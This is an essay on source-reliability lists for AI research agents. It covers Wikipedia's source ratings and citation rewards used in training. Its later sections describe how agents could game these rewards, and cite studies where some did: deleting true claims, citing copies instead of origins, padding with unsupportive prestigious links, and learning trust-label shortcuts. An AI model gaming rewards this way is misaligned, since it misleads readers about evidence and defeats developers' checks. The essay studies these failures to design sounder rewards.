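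### How Wikipedia's editors rate a source

Sources get onto the list because editors keep arguing about them. According to Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Instructions*, a source generally needs either two significant discussions or one completed request for comment, a formal process that invites the wider community's views. A discussion on the noticeboard where editors debate sources can count as significant with only two participants if its heading names the source. A rating may therefore reflect two brief exchanges or months of debate. In 2024, for example, 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish advocacy group that tracks antisemitism.

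When discussions disagree, requests for comment on the noticeboard take precedence, and a newer one overrides an older one. Among ordinary discussions, editors give more weight to those that are newer, more detailed or better attended. The result is one of five labels, which D'Ignazi and colleagues counted on March 30, 2023:

| Category | What it means for Wikipedia's editors | Domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
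| Generally reliable | Has a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking | 184 |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the context | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid, and never use for claims about a living person | 178 |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial facts about the source itself | 125 |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links because of persistent abuse, usually spam | 569 |

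Blacklisting is a response to abuse rather than a fifth level of reliability, and a blacklisted source also keeps one of the other labels.

Many ratings apply to only part of a site, and a domain filter can't capture that. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Wikipedia editors consider the technology site CNET generally reliable only before October 2020, Forbes only when its own staff wrote the article, and HuffPost only outside politics.

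The list also omits most good sources, because nobody disputes them. Its instructions advise leaving out sources that have no Wikipedia article, which excludes many specialist sites. Some ratings also suit an encyclopedia much better than a research agent. The "generally unreliable" category includes arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, which makes sense for Wikipedia because it prefers secondary sources that interpret research. If a designer blocked everything in that category, an agent asked about recent work in machine learning could not cite many of the original papers.

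Wikipedia has no pre-approved list of sources, as Johnson and colleagues point out, and no list of sources that editors can never use. People still tend to read its source ratings as such lists. On Wikipedia's perennial sources talk page, one editor complained that the page had become a list of "approved and unapproved sources" and that others had reverted every attempt to shorten it.

Listing a bad source seems to reduce its use. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) compared the year before a source was deprecated or blacklisted with the year after. The median time a citation to the source survived fell by more than two thirds. The share of articles citing any of these sources fell from 0.95% before 2018 to 0.17% in March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing sites on a separate list of 791 misleading news sources stayed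 at 0.65%, so a general cleanup of bad citations probably doesn't explain the fall.

Editors do much of this work after the decision. To deprecate a source, they update the list, add the domain to a bot's list of links to revert, change a filter that acts on new edits, and update a tool that tracks questionable citations. An agent's developers can enforce a decision much faster, but if they filter searches, fetches and finished reports separately, they also have to keep several copies of the list consistent.

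### Why the published counts differ

Researchers have published very different sizes for this list. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues counted 356 domains in September 2021. The March 2023 categories add up to 1,193. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) counted 880 in late 2025 for *What did Elon change?*, which compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia.

The studies counted differently, so their totals don't show that the list more than tripled and then shrank by a quarter. One entry can cover several domains, since a publisher may use different addresses for different countries or move a banned site repeatedly. Counting one domain per entry therefore gives a much smaller total than counting every address.

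The categories suggest that this explains much of the gap. Blacklisted domains rose from 18 in the 2021 count to 569 in March 2023, which accounts for about two thirds of the apparent growth. A few entries with long lists of addresses are the likelier cause of most of that rise, though editors may also have blacklisted some new sources in those 18 months.

A designer who reuses the list should record the date of the copy and whether the total counts sources or addresses. If a blocklist contains only the main address of each source, the agent can still cite the source's other addresses.

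### How little of the web has a rating

Even the longer counts cover a small part of what Wikipedia cites. Baigutanova and colleagues found that 23% of English articles cited a listed site, compared with 20% for the 356 domains counted in 2021. Adding about 800 domains thus raised coverage by only three percentage points, although the two studies also used copies of Wikipedia made about a year apart. The most cited sites tend to get onto a list early, so later additions cover less.

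Coverage is better on popular subjects. Triedman and Mantzarlis studied Wikipedia articles that had a counterpart in Grokipedia, which make up 12% of English articles but receive 69% of page views. Of these articles, 41.1% cited at least one "generally reliable" source, but such sources made up only 12.7% of the citations. Generally unreliable sources made up 2.9% and blacklisted ones 0.04%.

The share of websites with a rating is smaller still. D'Ignazi and colleagues found 376,566 domains in the citation histories of articles on five topics, across all languages. Even if all 1,193 listed domains were among them, only about 0.3% of the domains would have a rating.

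Commercial and independent databases are larger but have the same problem. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), the database that Vykopal and colleagues used, rates about 8,000 domains. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis that could match only 10.4% of 29 million English Wikipedia citations to an MBFC rating. That is partly because MBFC concentrates on news, while Wikipedia also cites books, journals and databases.

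Studies often drop unrated domains from their results. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an allowlist built from the same ratings would block every unrated domain. Suppose an agent cites 100 pages, of which 60 are on sites rated credible, 5 on sites rated unreliable and 35 on unrated sites. A study that drops the unrated sites will report that 92% of citations (60 of 65) were credible. An allowlist of credible sites would remove 40 of the 100 pages, including the 35 on unrated sites, while a blocklist of unreliable sites would remove 5.

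In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, some chatbot answers scored zero for support from credible sources because they relied on sites without an MBFC rating. An allowlist based on MBFC would have left those answers with no evidence, whether or not the sites were reliable.

### How ratings go out of date

A site can keep its address while a new owner changes how it works, so Wikipedia's editors rate CNET by period. They consider it generally reliable until Red Ventures took over in October 2020, disagree about the next two years, and consider it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. They downgraded it in February 2023. An agent would need an article's publication date to apply these ratings, because product reviews from 2015 and 2023 share the domain cnet.com.

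Expired domains are a more extreme case. If an owner stops renewing a domain, someone else can buy it and fill it with new material. Every allowlist with an entry for the old site then admits the new one. The buyer also gets any reputation the domain still has with readers and search engines.

When a publication changes its name, as MSNBC did when it became MS NOW, its domain may change too. An allowlist with only the old domain would then exclude all the new articles, and the agent would simply find less. A blocklist would also need the new domain to keep blocking the site.

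The rewritten CDC page on autism and vaccines shows that a site's standards can change without a sale or a move. In February 2026, English Wikipedia blacklisted Archive.today, a service that stores copies of web pages, after it had altered stored pages and launched a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with requests to overload it. Editors then began removing about 695,000 links to the service. Many of those links had presumably been added to preserve evidence. An agent that compares a page with an archived copy also relies on the archive to keep that copy unaltered.

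New sites also leave gaps in a list until someone rates them. Grokipedia launched on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 entries, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found 42 citations in it to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. English Wikipedia's editors had ruled against using Grokipedia by early February 2026, more than three months after the launch. The launch was one of the most publicized of the year, so a less prominent site could easily go unrated for much longer.

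### Asking a model to rate unfamiliar sites

Automation could help with both new and changed sites. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) tested a system that rates a site from its articles without knowing its name (*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*). They collected 25,141 articles from 300 domains. MBFC rates 100 of these domains low in credibility, 100 medium and 100 high.

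Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, judged whether each article was politically biased, used propaganda techniques or had a deceptive title. It also compared the article with the results of a Google search and labeled it factual, mixed or misleading. The system gave recent articles more weight:

weight = 1 / (*y*<sub>r</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub> + 1)

Here *y*<sub>r</sub> is the year of the site's most recent article and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the year of the article being weighted. An article from the latest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and so on. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, then turned the weighted results into a rating.

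The system matched MBFC's rating for 88.4% of domains, or 83.4% without the weighting by date. A separate test used 60 domains, half of them new, with articles published after Llama 3.3's release. The system matched 92% in that test. GPT-5.5, rating the same 60 domains from its training alone, matched 55.7%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

Examples of models rating sites by name show why that approach is risky. MBFC rates migrationcenter.co.uk low for credibility. Llama 3.3 rated it medium because the name suggested an immigration and visa service, which Eldifrawi and colleagues say was wrong. Google's Gemma 3 made up a description of gooddaytemple.com, another low-rated site, as an established charity in Temple City, California, with a published address and four stars from a charity evaluator. Llama 3.3 correctly rated the same site low, but only because it could find no information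 about it, and that reasoning would also give low ratings to good new sites.

These are small or older models, and a current agent could open the site instead of guessing. But a developer could easily reproduce the failure by accident, for instance by sending a model a spreadsheet of domain names and asking for ratings. Asking several models to vote may not help much. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models' ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.79) but only moderately with experts' ratings (0.50).

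Reading the articles is clearly better, but the 92% measures agreement with MBFC, so reproducing any bias in MBFC's ratings would raise the score. The test used only English articles, mostly about politics and current affairs, so it is weak evidence of how the system would rate the website of a hospital or a beekeeping association. The system's factual check may also be vulnerable to propaganda networks, because copies of a false story in the search results could count as confirmation.

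The system also needs enough articles from each site to rate it accurately. All 11 errors in the batch of results the researchers examined involved domains with fewer than eight articles. They had only one article from Fox News, and because it was neutral and factual, the system rated the whole outlet as highly credible, while MBFC rates the outlet low.

The weighting would be slow to detect a site that had recently gone bad. Suppose a site published the same number of articles each year for six years, all sound in the first five years and all misleading in the sixth. If the latest year's articles have a weight of 1, the older ones have a combined weight of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 1.45, so sound articles would still make up 59% of the total weight after a full year of misleading ones. Using only recent articles, as Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend, would mostly fix this.

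Like the model that D'Ignazi and colleagues trained on Wikipedia's editing history, this system is better suited to suggesting sites for review than to rating them on its own. If it misrated 8% of sites, it would get 40 wrong on a list of 500, which is too many to accept unchecked. However, all five errors in the test on new content were off by only one level.

### How many hours a list takes

As an illustration, suppose a company keeps an allowlist of 500 domains, reviews each one twice a year and spends 20 minutes on each review:

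500 × 2 × 20 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours a year

That is a little more than eight 40-hour weeks. The inputs are invented, and 20 minutes is probably too low. The articles in the credibility study averaged 567 words, so reading eight of them at 240 words a minute takes about 19 minutes. That leaves about one minute to check facts, find out who owns the site and write down the decision.

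The total also excludes new nominations and disputes. If each of the 120 editors who discussed the Anti-Defamation League spent only half an hour on it, that one decision took 60 hours of their combined time, as much as 180 routine reviews.

A short list for one specialty takes far less time to maintain. At the same rate, 15 domains would take 10 hours a year, and the two domains in the neurology trial would take 80 minutes. Spending an hour on each of the 15 sites every quarter would take 60 hours a year and let the maintainer read widely enough to notice a change. A specialist would also hear about many changes through ordinary work. Wikipedia's editors divide the work similarly, with separate source lists for subjects such as video games.

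The company could save time on a long list by reviewing less-cited sites less often. If it checked the 50 most cited domains every quarter and the other 450 once a year, the annual total would fall to about 217 hours. Software could check all 500 every week for redirects, new owners in the registration records and sudden changes in content, and flag those sites for immediate review. Without these alerts, a site that is reviewed twice a year and changes at a random time would stay on the list for an average of three months after the change, and for up to six.

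Using someone else's list saves most of this work, but its maintainers may stop updating it or start charging for it. Beall's List, a free list of journals suspected of publishing almost anything for a fee, went offline permanently in early 2017. Cabells, a company that sells a similar database, considered making it free but decided that building and maintaining it cost too much. If an outside list shuts down, an agent with a saved copy will keep applying the last version, and its reports won't show how old the ratings are.

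## What an agent learns when it is rewarded for citing listed sites

A developer can correct an outdated filter by editing its list. If the list was part of a training reward, the developer also has to retrain the model, because the list's effects are stored in the model's parameters. Those effects are harder to predict than a filter's, because an agent can often raise its score for citing listed sites without finding better evidence.

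### How training scores a long report

A program can check a short answer against a known correct one, but a long report has no single correct version. Developers therefore often score reports with a rubric, a list of things a good report on that question should contain. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes this approach as a research recipe that has become a default. The agent writes several reports on the same question, and a language model scores each one. Training compares these reports with one another, so even a small difference in score can matter when the reports are otherwise equally good.

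Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, published a complete reward of this kind. Their agent wrote eight reports per question, and each report received:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The rubric has seven criteria on average, which the judge model marks from 0 to 4. The citation score is itself a combination:

citations = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × citation format

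The judge scores support by comparing each claim with the text it cites. Recall is 1 if the text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the text is relevant and 0 if not. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, and the support score is the average over all claims. A claim without a citation gets 0 if the judge marks it as needing one. The format score depends on whether citations point to text the agent retrieved, and rises with the number of distinct sources, up to six.

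No part of this formula measures source reliability. The judge's instructions include the question, the claim and the cited text, but not the name of the website, so a supplement company's blog would count as full support for a claim about the company's own product. The rubric gives some protection, because its factual criteria come with supporting documents and a report that contradicts them can lose points. But the agent loses no points for a false claim that no criterion covers if it can find a page that agrees with the claim.

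An unreliable page can also pass every check in two other citation rewards from 2026. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) breaks a difficult question into single facts. An agent gets credit for a fact if its answer names the people or things involved, its cited pages support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives citations 15% of the total reward, with 40% of that share for valid source references and 60% for support.

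Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *DREAM* that a support check can miss false claims. They replaced true claims with plausible false ones, each with a citation that supported it. The citation score from DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test, stayed the same however many claims they replaced. The experiment used only 15 pairs of claims, but the result follows directly from checking each claim only against its own citation.

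### Adding the list as a gate or a bonus

A developer who wants the agent to prefer listed sites could add a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if any citation is off-list. The alternative is a weighted bonus:

reward with bonus = reward + *λ* × (share of citations that are on-list)

Here *λ* is the weight the developer chooses.

Suppose a report has 20 claims with one citation each and would get full marks under DeepRubric's formula. One claim is true and satisfies one of seven equally weighted criteria, but the only page that fully supports it is off-list. The agent has four options:

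| What the agent does with the claim | No list | Gate | Bonus, *λ* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cites the off-list page | 1.000 | 0 | 1.095 |
| Cites a listed page that partly supports it | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.098 |
| Keeps the claim but drops the citation | 0.994 | 0.994 | 1.094 |
| Deletes the claim | 0.929 | 0.929 | 1.029 |

Under the gate, deleting a true claim raises the score from 0 to 0.929. The agent scores even higher by keeping the claim, because the rubric rewards its content whether or not the report cites anything for it. Keeping the claim without a source scores 0.994 and citing a weaker listed page scores 0.998, but both give the reader the same claim with worse evidence.

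A gate can also make it safer to cite nothing. If this report had no citations, none would be off-list. It would lose the citation score and a little of the format score, but still get 0.76. A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of citations.

Early in training, a gate may give the agent almost nothing to learn from. If each of a report's 20 citations independently has an 80% chance of being on-list, only about 1% of reports will have all 20 on-list and pass. In about 91% of groups of eight, every report would get zero, so the better ones would score no higher than the worse ones. An agent that started near the 21% in the Icelandic experiment would practically never pass.

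Gates can work well when they test something the developer wants. Zhang, Lv and colleagues give credit for well-cited facts only if the final answer is correct. When they gave that credit to wrong answers too, their smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. However, they could check correctness because their questions have known answers. A gate on domains would instead check whether the cited sites are listed, which is a much weaker signal than correctness.

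The bonus is gentler. In this example, deleting the claim would increase the reward only if *λ* were above about 1.4, which would make the list more important than the rest of the reward combined. Dropping the citation increases the reward once *λ* exceeds 0.12, and switching to the weaker listed page does so once it exceeds 0.04. Below 0.04, the honest citation earns the highest reward, and the bonus still favors a listed page when it supports the claim equally well. That seems close to what most developers would want, but a bonus this small may have little effect because ordinary inconsistency in the judge's scores could easily be larger.

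These thresholds depend on DeepRubric's weights, so a developer using another reward would have to recalculate them. In general, the bonus for citing a listed site should be smaller than the reward the agent loses when that site supports the claim less well than an unlisted one.

It's uncertain how much a citation reward changes an agent's overall performance. *DR Tulu* (2025), which introduced the citation reward that DeepRubric adapted, compared two runs that differed only in whether that reward stayed on later in training. The average benchmark score was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. Both runs started from a model already trained with the reward, so good citation habits may have persisted. A reward for citing listed sites could similarly change which sites an agent cites without changing its benchmark scores much, so the developer might not notice the damage.

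### Averaging the authority of domains

A bonus can reward some listed sites more than others. DREAM includes a graded score called Domain Authoritativeness, though Ben Avraham and colleagues designed it to evaluate finished reports, not to train agents. To compute the score, DREAM reduces each cited address to its main domain and counts each domain once. A language model then rates each domain from 1 to 10, with government agencies and leading universities at 9 or 10 and social media or unverified blogs at 3 or below. The report's score is the average rating divided by 10.

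Suppose a report on canceling a subscription cites four domains with ratings of 10, 9, 8 and 3. The last is a forum where former customers describe what actually happened when they tried to cancel. The score is:

(10 + 9 + 8 + 3) / 40 = 0.75

If the agent drops the forum, the score becomes:

(10 + 9 + 8) / 30 = 0.90

The report has lost its only direct evidence on the main question, but its authority score has risen by 0.15.

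An agent could reach the same score by keeping the forum and adding citations to six more domains rated 10, even if those citations supported only background facts. The score also counts each domain once, regardless of how much the report depends on it. A report with thirty citations to the forum and one to each of the other sites would still score 0.75.

DREAM's other metrics would catch some of this. One checks whether the report includes essential facts identified by a separate agent, so dropping the forum could lower that score. Another looks for outside evidence for and against the report's main claims. The problem would be much worse if a developer trained an agent to maximize the authority score alone. SourceBench avoids part of the problem by grading the cited page instead of the domain, but an agent could still raise any simple average of those grades by deleting its lowest-rated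 source.

### Scoring well without better evidence

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to cite listed domains and then checked whether it satisfied the list without improving its evidence, so the habits below are inferences from the formulas. There is good evidence, though, that agents exploit gaps in similar rewards. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues stopped checking that supported facts connected to the final answer, their agent learned to get credit for facts about unrelated people or things, and its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

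I think an agent rewarded for citing listed sites is most likely to learn to read one page and cite another. It finds a claim on an unlisted blog, then searches for a listed site that repeats it. This is good research if the listed page is the original source or its writer checked the claim independently. If the writer copied the claim from the blog, the evidence is no better and the reader can't see where the claim came from.

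Agents already cite copies even when they are not rewarded for citing listed sites. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to the same original evidence. Rewarding an agent for citing listed sites would give it a reason to look for such copies.

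Some training methods could strengthen this habit. Dr.Credit also rewards an agent for reading pages that add new evidence, whether or not the report later cites them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that this improved reports, but combined with a gate on citations, it would reward the agent for reading off-list pages and then penalize it for citing them.

An agent can also add prestigious citations that don't support its claims. Suppose a blog fully supports a claim and the agent adds a link to a famous journal that doesn't. Dr.Credit checks the sources both together and separately, so the claim's support score falls from 1 to 0.67. DeepRubric combines the cited texts when it measures recall, but its description doesn't make clear whether it judges their relevance together or one by one. If it judges them together, the extra link doesn't lower the score. Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at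 most 20 cited pages so that an agent can't raise its score by citing a huge number of pages.

Evidence from models' own citations suggests that rewards can encourage models to cite more. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a scoring model only on surface features of citations, never on whether the cited works exist. It gave the higher score to answers from models that had gone through post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations. Asking for citations also sharply raised the rate of fabricated ones in post-trained models, but not in most raw ones. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a result of rewards, because following the instruction to cite could produce the same pattern. A web agent that must cite retrieved pages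 has less room to invent sources, but it can still add real ones that contribute nothing to its answer.

An agent can also easily score well by citing a company's press release on a listed news site, because the release fully supports the company's claim and the site is on the list.

A stronger judge might not expose any of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those from a panel of three leading models, and treats a gap as a sign that the agent has learned to exploit the training judge's errors. But the panel and the training judge apply the same criteria, so if a criterion covers only whether the cited site is on the list, the panel will give the same answer as the weakest judge. The developer needs to check the evidence separately, for example by comparing the page where the agent first found each claim with the page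 it cited. Making that comparison for agents trained with no list, with a bonus or with a gate would test these predictions directly.

### Learning to trust the label

The closest existing experiment is by Su, Yang and Zhang (2026). In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, they gave fact-checking models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labeled as high, medium, low or unknown trust. They then swapped the high and low labels without changing the wording of the evidence or the source names.

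The models usually became less confident and requested more searches when the trust labels were lowered, which is reasonable. But swapping the labels also changed 4% to 23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to half of those from an existing fact-checker. In one case, two passages from ice.gov gave figures for the removal of gang members. The model's verdict was "supported" when the passages had high-trust labels and "not enough information" when they had low-trust ones.

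Reinforcement learning made the larger Qwen3 model more sensitive to source-trust labels in all six test settings. In the main setting, the share of verdicts that changed with the label rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. Trust was not part of the reward, but every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so the label helped predict the right answer. A reward for citing listed sites could teach a similar shortcut much more directly.

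Many of the changed verdicts are defensible, because most were switches to or from "not enough information", and a cautious fact-checker might withhold judgment when its sources are weak. Switches between "supports" and "refutes" are harder to justify, and they became less common in the larger model after training. The models were fairly small and judged evidence someone else had collected, so the results may not carry over to a current research agent.

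Su and colleagues rewarded the smaller model for using the labels properly, and in one version gave extra credit for abstaining on weak evidence. Neither reward clearly reduced the problem. Training on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped, cut the rate of changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings, but had no detectable effect on the larger model.

### Rewards that don't need a list

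The simplest remedy is to enforce the list in the search and fetch tools and leave it out of the reward. The agent then never sees an off-list page, so it has no reason to hide where it found a claim or to delete the claim. Zhu, Wei and colleagues did something similar to save money and time, letting their agent search only local copies of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers during training.

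When tested on the live web, the agent matched the best comparable open system on report quality. But it had never practiced choosing between a journal and a forum, and its reward would not have taught it to. An agent trained this way suits a product that keeps the restriction, though the product still loses the coverage that unlisted sites would add. For use on the open web, I would include unreliable pages in the training searches and score how the agent handles them.

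Another option is to score the evidence for each claim on whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the page is a suitable source for it, as in Seo and colleagues' ratings by subject. A former customer's forum post might get 0.6 for a claim about how a cancellation works but close to zero for one about a drug's side effects.

Rewarding an agent for the average score of its evidence works only if deleting a claim doesn't raise the reward. Suppose a question requires four points, and the evidence for them scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.825. If the agent deletes the last point and the reward averages over the remaining claims, the score rises to 0.90. If the reward always divides by the four required points, the score falls to 0.675. The required points can come from the rubric, although it will miss some that are found only in obscure sources.

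Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model that assesses several sources together. It applies a series of checks, including whether at least two sources support the main claim, whether those sources are independent and whether the answer addresses disagreements. An answer's label is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Training a small model on this reward alone raised its average label from 2.83 to 4.19, as scored by a separate, much stronger judge. The searches were fixed in advance, so the gain came entirely from how the model wrote its answers and cited the pages it already had.

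That result is encouraging, but the judge used the same checks, so it mostly shows that the model learned to pass them. The checks consider authority only when sources conflict, so two independent but unreliable pages that agree can apparently earn the top label. An answer that cites a single excellent primary source fails the second check and gets a 2. Zhao and colleagues also recognize that a model might learn to pass off copies as independent confirmation. When all the retrieved support comes from one origin, no honest answer can score above 3, so they separately examine answers that score higher.

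Rewarding the agent for tracing a claim to its origin would more directly discourage it from citing copies. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to do part of this. The model receives a passage from a scientific paper, searches for candidates for a citation in it, and gets a yes-or-no reward for selecting the paper the author cited. The author's choice is a convenient but imperfect target, since authors often cite a review or a well-known later paper instead of the original.

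*STAMP* (2026) rewards the search steps that first found the documents supporting an answer, but those documents may be copies of the original source. A developer could build on this by giving extra credit when the agent finds a claim in a news story and then cites the study behind it. If the origin turns out to be an anonymous forum post, the agent should still get credit for citing it and describing it accurately, so that it doesn't learn to stop at a more respectable copy.

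Finally, the reward can give the agent credit for reporting that it found no adequate source. If that report and an unsupported claim both score zero, the agent loses nothing by guessing. Suppose a claim that passes the judge scores 1 and a weak guess passes 30% of the time. The report then has to score more than 0.3, or guessing will score higher on average. If the report scores nearly as much as a supported answer, the agent will stop searching too early.

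Permission to abstain may not be enough without such a reward. The open models that Naboulsi tested almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. Naboulsi also cites a study of more advanced models in which prompts that allowed abstention, among other changes, raised the abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%.

To reward declining fairly, the developer has to know when good evidence is missing. Naboulsi's test included 300 questions that had no correct citation because the works they asked about didn't exist, as searches of several databases confirmed. Including some questions like these in training would let the agent earn credit for declining, but not on every question. The credit should depend on whether adequate evidence exists within the agent's reach, not on whether a listed site has it. An agent that can read the whole web but is rewarded for declining whenever the listed sites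 have no answer would learn to leave out the same true claims as one trained with a gate.
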